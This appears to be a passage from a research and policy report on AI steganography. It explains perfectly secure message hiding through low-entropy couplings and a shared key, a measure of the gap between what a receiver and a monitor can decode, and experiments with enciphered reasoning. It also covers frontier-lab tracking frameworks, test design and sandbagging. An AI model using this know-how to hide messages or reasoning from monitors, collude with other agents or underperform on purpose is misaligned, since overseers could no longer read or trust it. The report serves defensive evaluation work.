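Even a small difference in word choice becomes detectable over many choices. Suppose a model normally chooses equally between "big" and "large", but hiding a message carelessly makes it choose "big" 60 percent of the time. The divergence is only about 0.03 bits per choice, but over 1,000 choices it is about 29 bits. That would give a monitor that knew both distributions odds of hundreds of millions to one in favor of a hidden message.

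Hiding messages in human writing with perfect security is hard because the exact probability distribution of human writing is unknown. Software can get a language model's exact distribution by reading the probability of every possible next token. Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* describes how Christian Schroeder de Witt, Samuel Sokota and colleagues used this in 2023 to hide messages with perfect security. An observer might recognize the text as AI-generated, but couldn't tell whether it contained a hidden message. According to *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023), they tested their method with GPT-2, an early language model, and WaveRNN, which generates audio.

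*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates their central theorem that hiding is perfectly secure if and only if it uses a *coupling*, which links two random choices while leaving the probabilities of each unchanged. For example, suppose the model would write "big" 75 percent of the time and "large" 25 percent, and the sender wants to hide a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

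| Hidden bit | "big" | "large" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

If the bit is 0, the program writes "big". If it is 1, the program picks "big" or "large" with equal probability. A monitor sees "big" exactly 75 percent of the time, as it would without a message. A receiver who sees "large" knows that the bit was 1, and one who sees "big" knows that it was probably 0. The word conveys 0.31 bits on average, and the program uses later words to resolve the remaining uncertainty. The researchers also proved that the most efficient perfectly secure method is the coupling with the lowest entropy, which here is the one in the table.

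The example works only if the hidden bits are as random as coin tosses. If they were mostly zeros, "big" would appear too often. The sender therefore first encrypts the message with a secret key shared with the receiver, which makes the bits look random to everyone else.

Without the key, a better reader has no advantage against such a message, even if it knows the method and has a copy of the model. The receiver doesn't need to read well either, because software does the decoding.

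### Whether a model acting alone can hide this well

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The sender and receiver already share a secret key that the monitor doesn't have.
- The sender knows the exact distribution of ordinary text. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that some assumption about the source of cover texts is unavoidable.
- In schemes built on a language model, the receiver can reproduce the sender's probabilities, which normally takes the same model and the same prompt.
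- The monitor only reads the text and doesn't alter it.

These are demanding even for people with good software. Yan and colleagues list practical obstacles. For example, the sender's and receiver's computers may calculate slightly different probabilities, or their software may split the text into different tokens. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the 2023 method makes some errors and is too slow to use easily with a full vocabulary. Newer methods that also leave the distribution unchanged need less computation.

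A model that is simply writing an answer doesn't meet the assumptions. It can't read its own exact probabilities or control the random draw that selects each token, because software outside the model does both. It also has no obvious way to hide a key, such as GPT-4.1's choice of bird, from its developer, who has its weights and can record its prompts.

An agent that can run programs comes closer, because it could run a small model with software that hides messages in the model's text. Dimgba and Williams cite research in which such agents built sophisticated steganographic systems. The agent would still have to get a key to its partner unnoticed. Its messages would also read like the small model's writing, so a monitor that compared them with the agent's usual style might detect the change.

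People are the more realistic danger. Dimgba and Williams describe a sender who intercepts a model's output and has a copy of the model, and another who has compromised the software that selects the model's tokens. But the proofs don't guarantee that a message will survive rewriting, so a monitor that can't detect a message may still be able to destroy it.

### Measuring what each reader gains

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure called the steganographic gap, which can detect even a perfectly hidden message because it depends on what readers can do with a text. It is based on *usable information*, which differs from reader to reader. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but someone without the key can't use it.

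*V-information* expresses this as a number. Let *Y* be a fact that the reader wants to predict, *X* what the reader already knows, and *Z* the text. *V* is the set of methods that the reader is able to use. A reader who gave probability *p* to what turned out to be the truth incurs a penalty of −log₂ *p*, so confident mistakes cost the most. The *V*-entropy, *H*, is the lowest average penalty that any method in *V* can achieve. The usable information in the text is the reduction in this penalty:

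*I*(*Z* → *Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the monitor's:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(monitor).

Suppose the text hides the answer to a yes-or-no question and both answers are equally likely. Before reading, the best anyone can do is give each answer a probability of 50 percent, which has a penalty of 1 bit. After reading, the receiver is right 90 percent of the time and is *calibrated*, so it also gives its answer a probability of 90 percent. Its average penalty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so it has gained 0.53 bits. If the monitor is still guessing, it has gained nothing, and the gap between the two is 0.53 bits. If the monitor improves to match the receiver, it also gains 0.53 bits and the gap is zero.

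| Monitor's accuracy | Monitor's gain | Gap, with the receiver at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.34 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

The monitor has to improve faster than the receiver to catch up with it. Suppose a new generation of models raises the receiver's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent and the monitor's from 50 to 60. Both improve by ten points, but the gap between them grows from 0.28 to 0.50 bits of information, because the first few points above chance add very little.

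In practice, comparing models by the probabilities they assign is unreliable, because the results also reflect the models' style and confidence. Anwar and colleagues therefore define *generalised V-information*, which replaces the penalty with any measure of success suited to the task. If the measure is accuracy, usable information is a reader's accuracy with the text minus its accuracy without it. In the example, the receiver gains 40 percentage points and the monitor gains none, so the gap is 40 points. When both readers improve by ten points, the gap stays the same instead of widening, so whether monitors appear to be keeping up depends partly on the measure.

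They also use a *normalised gap*, which divides the gap by the receiver's gain. A value of 1 means the monitor gets no benefit from the text, and 0 means it benefits as much as the receiver.

### What the experiments found

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mainly on visible codes, so their experiments concern encoded reasoning more than disguised text. In the simplest experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The same model then acted as the receiver, which read this reasoning in plain English, and as the monitor, which read a version with some words enciphered by shifting each letter 13 places. With about half the words in cipher, the text raised the receiver's accuracy by 59 points and the monitor's by 35, a gap of 24 points. When every word was in cipher, the text did not improve the monitor's accuracy.

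A weak monitor can make hidden information seem harmless. When a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters read the reasoning in plain English, the gap was minus 19 points. The small model solved fewer problems by itself, so it had more to gain from reading a solution. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was still slightly negative, although the monitor was clearly missing information.

A newer monitor isn't necessarily better. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a more complicated cipher about programs that contained a secret. After training on 5,000 examples, the fine-tuned model recovered the secret 87 percent of the time when given its own reasoning. Ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered it 80 percent of the time, and the more advanced GPT-5 only 30 percent. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may have similarities that help them read each other's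 codes, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have interfered.

The same experiment shows why the normalised gap should be interpreted carefully. With 6,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model recovered the secret only 24 percent of the time and GPT-5 never did. The normalised gap rose from 0.65 to 1, even though the fine-tuned model's advantage over GPT-5 fell from 56 percentage points to 24.

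The best evidence that defenders can catch up comes from a coin-flip tracking task in which researchers trained models to use code words, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A monitor with more room to reason worked out the code more often, and the gap between its gain and the receiver's shrank. They then trained a small model to rewrite the reasoning so that a monitor could use it, without making it less useful to the receiver. With this rewriting, the monitor's gain rose from about 4 points to 48 while the receiver's stayed at 51, and the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06.

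The improvement is impressive, but the code had only four words, and the training relied on questions with known answers. Training such a rewriter against an unknown code with an unknown purpose would be much harder.

### What evaluators may lack

To calculate the gap, an evaluator needs a receiver that can decode the text and a trusted monitor of similar ability that doesn't have the code. The evaluator must also be able to show both the same text and observe their responses safely. This is practical for a model's own reasoning, because the model that wrote the text is also its receiver. It is harder for messages between agents run by different companies, because the evaluator may have access to only one agent.

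The evaluator also has to ask the right question. A letter shift changes words but not numerals, so enciphered mathematics showed almost no gap on the question of what the answer was, but a very large one on whether the reasoning mentioned being tested. Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of questions can catch everything, because a sender with a perfect cipher can always hide something unrelated to all of them. Adding questions can still help, because it never increases what the sender can hide and may reduce it.

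The measure can also miss a message that becomes useful only after testing. Suppose a message says only that the right action is the opposite of whatever a certain signal indicates, and the signal doesn't appear until the model is in use. During testing, the message helps neither the receiver nor the monitor, so the gap is zero. Once the signal appears, the receiver can work out the right action, but the monitor can't.

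The measured gap is also only as accurate as the elicitation. It will be too large if the evaluator doesn't elicit the monitor's full ability, and too small if the receiver underperforms. A receiver that recognizes the test might underperform deliberately. But it would have to match the monitor's level to close the gap exactly, so Anwar and colleagues suggest using several monitors and keeping their identities secret.

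Nobody seems to have measured the gap between attackers and defenders on well-disguised text across several generations of models, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether monitors are keeping up.

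## What developers and regulators measure, and what tracking would require

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it reported that the model had reached the highest level of danger on its scale for cyberattacks. The company therefore strengthened its safeguards and made the model refuse more advanced hacking tasks. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but the announcement gave no threshold at which this would have delayed the release.

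The cyber result crossed a *threshold*, a level at which a developer has committed in advance to act. The monitoring result is a *reported indicator*, which a developer measures and publishes without such a commitment. A developer could track the ability to read hidden messages with either a threshold or a reported indicator.

### Where hidden messages would fit in OpenAI's list

OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company described in May as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Its three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, so steganography is not included. A model that reaches the High threshold in a Tracked Category needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

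Reading hidden messages would have trouble meeting OpenAI's criteria for a tracked capability. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could lead to a harm that nobody could have brought about with older tools, such as those available in 2021, and people already had software for hiding and decoding messages then. This objection is weaker for collusion between AI agents, because the agents are new. OpenAI also requires a test that closely reflects the potential for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A decoding score is weak evidence of that potential.

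OpenAI also has five Research Categories for abilities that don't qualify for tracking but deserve study. Some of these abilities cause no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against the tracked risks, and hidden messages fit this description well. The closest category is "Undermining Safeguards", whose examples include deception and "colluding with oversight models".

This category of ability has a consequence once a model has reached High or Critical in a tracked category. OpenAI then requires the argument for the model's safeguards to hold up despite any such ability that testers discover. Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity, so if testers found that it could hide its reasoning from a monitor, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards still worked. But this category of ability doesn't define a level of skill, and the rule has no effect until someone looks for the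 ability.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, so OpenAI's list doesn't show what the whole industry tracks. Laws and codes also use broad categories that could cover hidden messages without naming them. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers loss of control, among other areas, and a developer could reasonably test for collusion or hidden reasoning under that heading.

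### What the published tests cover

Most of the relevant tests measure *monitorability*, or how well monitors can catch a misbehaving system. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests for this and examined how the results change with longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and initial training. In March 2026, OpenAI added tests of how well models can control what they write in their chain of thought, and found that the models struggled to do so.

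According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra struggled less in the company's tests, which explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still seems to have difficulty concealing the reasoning that complex tasks need.

Neither reason has to involve a hidden message. A model that solves a problem in fewer steps leaves less for a monitor to read, and one that controls its wording may leave out the incriminating part. These tests are therefore useful for judging a safety case based on the chain of thought, but a fall in the score doesn't show that a model has learned steganography. They also measure what a model writes, which is almost no evidence of whether it can read messages that someone else has encoded.

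The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This matters for existing safeguards because developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning. OpenAI, for instance, runs classifiers on Astra's reasoning and actions, and these automatically stop activity that looks unauthorized.

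Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* measures whether a model can work out its circumstances and whether it can reason about and get around oversight. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully once in use, and they base a safety case for Gemini models on this argument. Hiding messages would count as stealth, but stealth takes many other forms, so a stealth score is a poor measure of how well a model can decode hidden messages.

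For covert injection, the success rates in system cards come closest, although they don't separate out encoded instructions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers adopt common standards for measuring monitorability and make it a key metric in development and deployment decisions, rather than only report it. If developers followed this advice, a bad result would at least have to influence a decision, even without a fixed threshold.

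### Scores for a tracking test

A test of hidden messages should score noticing and decoding separately, because a single score can hide which step a model fails at. Suppose two models each recover 9 percent of hidden messages when nobody tells them to look. Model A notices 10 percent of the messages and decodes 90 percent of those it notices, while Model B notices 90 percent and decodes 10 percent of those. If an attacker adds a hint that there is a message, A's score could rise to about 90 percent, but B's would barely change. B would improve with a program for extracting the symbols.

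| Ability | What the model receives | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Texts with and without messages, and an ordinary request such as "summarize this" | Messages mentioned, and false alarms |
| Finding the rule | A text that contains a message | Whether the rule it states produces the message when a program applies it |
| Extracting | The text and the rule | Symbols copied correctly |
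| Reconstructing | The correct symbols | Messages recovered exactly |
| Obeying | A harmless instruction, once encoded and once in plain text | What the model does in each case |
| Hiding | A message and an unrelated question | Whether a strong decoder recovers the message and a monitor misses it |

Testers should run the noticing test a second time, asking the model directly whether each text contains a hidden message. The difference between the two runs would show how many messages the model misses only because it wasn't asked to look for them.

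The plain-text version of each instruction provides a baseline for the obedience score. If a model obeys 5 percent of the plain instructions and 5 percent of the encoded ones it decodes, its training against injections works equally well on both. If it instead obeys 30 percent of the encoded ones it decodes, that training works less well on encoded instructions.

Hidden reasoning needs a separate test. Karpov reports separately whether a model evades the monitor, refuses the task, encodes correctly and solves the hidden problem. A single combined score would not distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails.

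### Controls and a stated monitor

The test needs about as many texts without hidden messages as with them, and the two groups should be as similar as possible. The same model should write both, at the same length and in answer to the same questions. Otherwise a monitor may respond to differences in subject or style rather than to the hidden messages.

A result such as "the monitor missed 80 percent of the messages" also depends on the monitor, so testers should state which model served as the monitor and what they asked it. They should also test the monitor itself, as Schulz and colleagues did when they checked whether theirs passed harmless texts and flagged texts with conspicuous additions.

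Tracking would work best with two monitors, one that stays the same from year to year and one that is the best available at the time. Suppose this year's model gets 10 percent of its messages past the fixed monitor and next year's gets 40 percent past it, while the best available monitor misses 10 percent in both years. The fixed monitor's results would show that models have become better at hiding messages, and the other monitor's results would show that oversight has kept up.

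### Getting the best out of the model

Testers can start with the least help and add more until the model succeeds. They might first give it only the text, then the encoding rule, then worked examples and Python, and finally train it on the task. They need to score each step separately because the result can depend on the conditions. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, it depended on whether models had a private scratchpad and an agreed encoding scheme.

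The encoding rules should also vary. The rules in *StegoBench* range from swapping words to changing sentence structure to choosing among a model's likely next words. Published rules will eventually end up in training data, so testers should keep some unpublished and invent new ones for each round.

Refusals are a practical obstacle to testing. Schulz and colleagues had to leave Claude models out of most of their prompting experiments because the requests triggered Anthropic's safety refusals, although the knapsack prompts did not trigger any. A refusal isn't evidence that a model lacks the skill. Developers can test versions of their models that refuse less, and so can government institutes if developers give them access, but most outside researchers can't.

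Training is the expensive part, and the model's responses would cost fairly little. Six encoding rules, each with 300 texts that carry messages and 300 that don't, make 3,600 texts. Testing each text with and without the rule takes 7,200 responses. At 10,000 tokens per response, the total is 72 million tokens, which costs $3,600 at Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens. Even if every response used 176,000 tokens, as many as Fable needed for the Urquhart cipher, the total cost at that price would be about $63,000.

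A developer would have to repeat the test for each new model and whenever it gives an existing model new tools. For dangerous capabilities in general, CSIS similarly recommends that government agencies that buy frontier systems require recurring evaluations, and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

### What zero successes can prove

If a model tries 50 times to get a hidden message past a monitor to another model and fails every time, its true success rate might still be 2 percent. A model with that rate would fail 50 times in a row about 36 percent of the time.

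To find the highest rate that is still plausible, testers usually look for the rate *p* at which *n* straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, so the method is called the *rule of three*. For 50 trials, the rule gives 6 percent, and the exact answer is 5.8 percent.

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Successes at that rate in 10,000 messages |
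|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If agents tried to hide 70,000 messages, about as many as in the Hugging Face incident, and succeeded 5.8 percent of the time, about 4,000 would get through, and one may be enough if it contains a password. Even at a success rate of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 messages gets through is 63 percent.

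Testers need to record why each attempt failed, because the danger depends on the reason. If every failed message was caught by the monitor, the agents have only about a 0.3 percent chance of getting even two messages in a row past it, and their overseers will soon find out. But if messages fail because the other model can't decode them, the agents can keep trying at little risk.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester tries ten messages five times each and gets nearly the same result every time, the fifty trials are worth little more than ten, and the true rate could be as high as 26 percent. Similarly, 3,000 failures with acrostics are no evidence about messages hidden in word lengths. By this method, the 83 failed attempts at hidden mathematics in Karpov's early version were consistent with a success rate of up to 3.5 percent, and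 that limit applies only to the kinds of problem and encoding tested.

The same limit applies to false alarms. A monitor that raises none on 50 clean texts might still flag nearly 6 percent of all clean texts, which would make it useless for most purposes.

Small tests are also bad at detecting growth. If last year's model succeeded in none of 50 trials, this year's model has to succeed in at least six of 50 for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, 5 percent level). Three successes could be an early warning, but the developer would have to run more trials to find out.

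A threshold can also apply when a developer cannot prove that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had seen large advances in its tests and had expert assessments, so its conclusion did not rest only on a lack of data. A developer that applied the same standard to hidden reasoning would have to decide in advance what success rate is low enough to rule out the capability, and 50 failed attempts would rarely be enough to establish that.

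### A model that hides the skill

More trials don't help if the model fails on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Sandbagging is a particular problem for this capability because a model trying to send hidden messages would benefit from appearing unable to do so.

OpenAI lists sandbagging as a Research Category. If it finds sandbagging, it plans either to elicit the ability in a way that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. For hidden messages, a developer could base that limit on the best score of any comparable model, including those fine-tuned for the task.

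Some sandbagging can be detected from the scores. Suppose a model has to say which of 100 texts contain hidden messages, and half of them do. Guessing would get about 50 right, and would get 30 or fewer right only about four times in 100,000. A model that scores 30 must therefore be able to tell the texts apart. But a more careful model would aim for 50, which would look like guessing. Testers can also look for inconsistent results, such as a model decoding a hard code but failing at an easier one, though this is weak evidence because real models' abilities are uneven.

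In December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise that evaluated ten ways to detect sandbagging. Lip (2026) warns in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a detector that catches a fixed example of sandbagging may miss one that has adapted to the detector. Training the model on correct examples is often a stronger check than any prompt, because a sandbagging model then has to resist learning as well as hide what it knows. The model can resist reinforcement learning more easily, by never trying the behaviour that would be rewarded.

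### Looking for the skill in how a model learns

Another approach is to look for indirect signs of the skill. In *transfer learning*, knowing one task affects how well a learner picks up another, as a pianist will usually learn the organ faster than a beginner. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) propose using such effects to test whether a model can reason in hidden text, because they see hidden reasoning as a threat to chain-of-thought monitoring. They published the proposal on December 4 with their code and experimental results.

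Any such method has to distinguish models that have the skill from models that don't, which requires examples of both. The models that Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned would be useful examples. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, learned to reason in hidden text on the shell game but not on the running sum, so a good method should give different results for the two tasks.

Fast learning of one skill isn't enough by itself to predict how soon a model will learn a related one. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, started learning messaging quickly, which would have misled a tester about how soon it would learn hidden reasoning on the running sum. Tests that involve training also require more access to commercial models than outsiders usually have, so developers would probably have to run them.

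### Three options compared

| | Formal threshold | Reported indicator | No separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Act when a model reaches a set level | Publish the scores for every new model | Test for leaks, collusion and other harms directly |
| Cost | Training-based elicitation, many trials and possible delays | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars in model responses, plus staff time | None beyond existing tests |
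| Main benefit | A rise has consequences before release | A record of how models and monitors are changing | More money for tests closer to actual harm |
| Main weakness | Nobody has agreed on a level | A developer can publish a bad score and do nothing | Hidden coordination may go unseen in the other tests |

A threshold for reading hidden messages would be hard to set. Gemini-3.5-Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, recovered more than 80 percent of its binary messages, so a threshold of, say, 50 percent on that task would apply to nearly every stronger model from the start. A developer would have to either put safeguards on all of them or ignore its own rule. Raising the threshold to 99 percent wouldn't help much, because the harm depends more on what the model does with a message than on the last few percentage points of accuracy.

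A threshold is easier to define for hidden reasoning, which most models still can't do. A developer could set it at the point where a model solves hidden problems more often than it does with filler text, while a specified monitor flags nothing suspicious. The developer would still have to decide which cover texts count, since GPT-5.5 beat its no-written-reasoning baseline in the knapsack task but not in ordinary prose. If a model crossed the threshold, the developer could still release it, but agree to stop treating a clean chain of thought as evidence of safety on long tasks and to rely on other safeguards. OpenAI's rule for "Undermining Safeguards" already works roughly like this, and the company could use a defined test to decide when to apply it.

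A reported indicator takes much less work and would supply data that are now missing, namely scores for successive models on the same tests. It could also lead to a threshold later, as OpenAI expects that some Research Categories may become tracked ones. However, detailed results would show attackers which codes a monitor misses. CSIS advises developers to disclose enough for others to audit their tests without publishing instructions for misuse. Here, that could mean publishing the scores and keeping some of the encoding rules private.

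A separate test of whether models can read hidden messages is least needed for covert injection, because a developer can add encoded instructions to its existing injection tests and see whether the model obeys them. Going without one is riskier for collusion and hidden reasoning. A collusion test may catch agents that leak files or fix prices, whatever channel they use, but a tester who relies on reading the agents' messages will miss a hidden plan that they haven't yet carried out. Developers would also not know whether their monitors can read hidden text, and they depend on those monitors more as models take on longer tasks.
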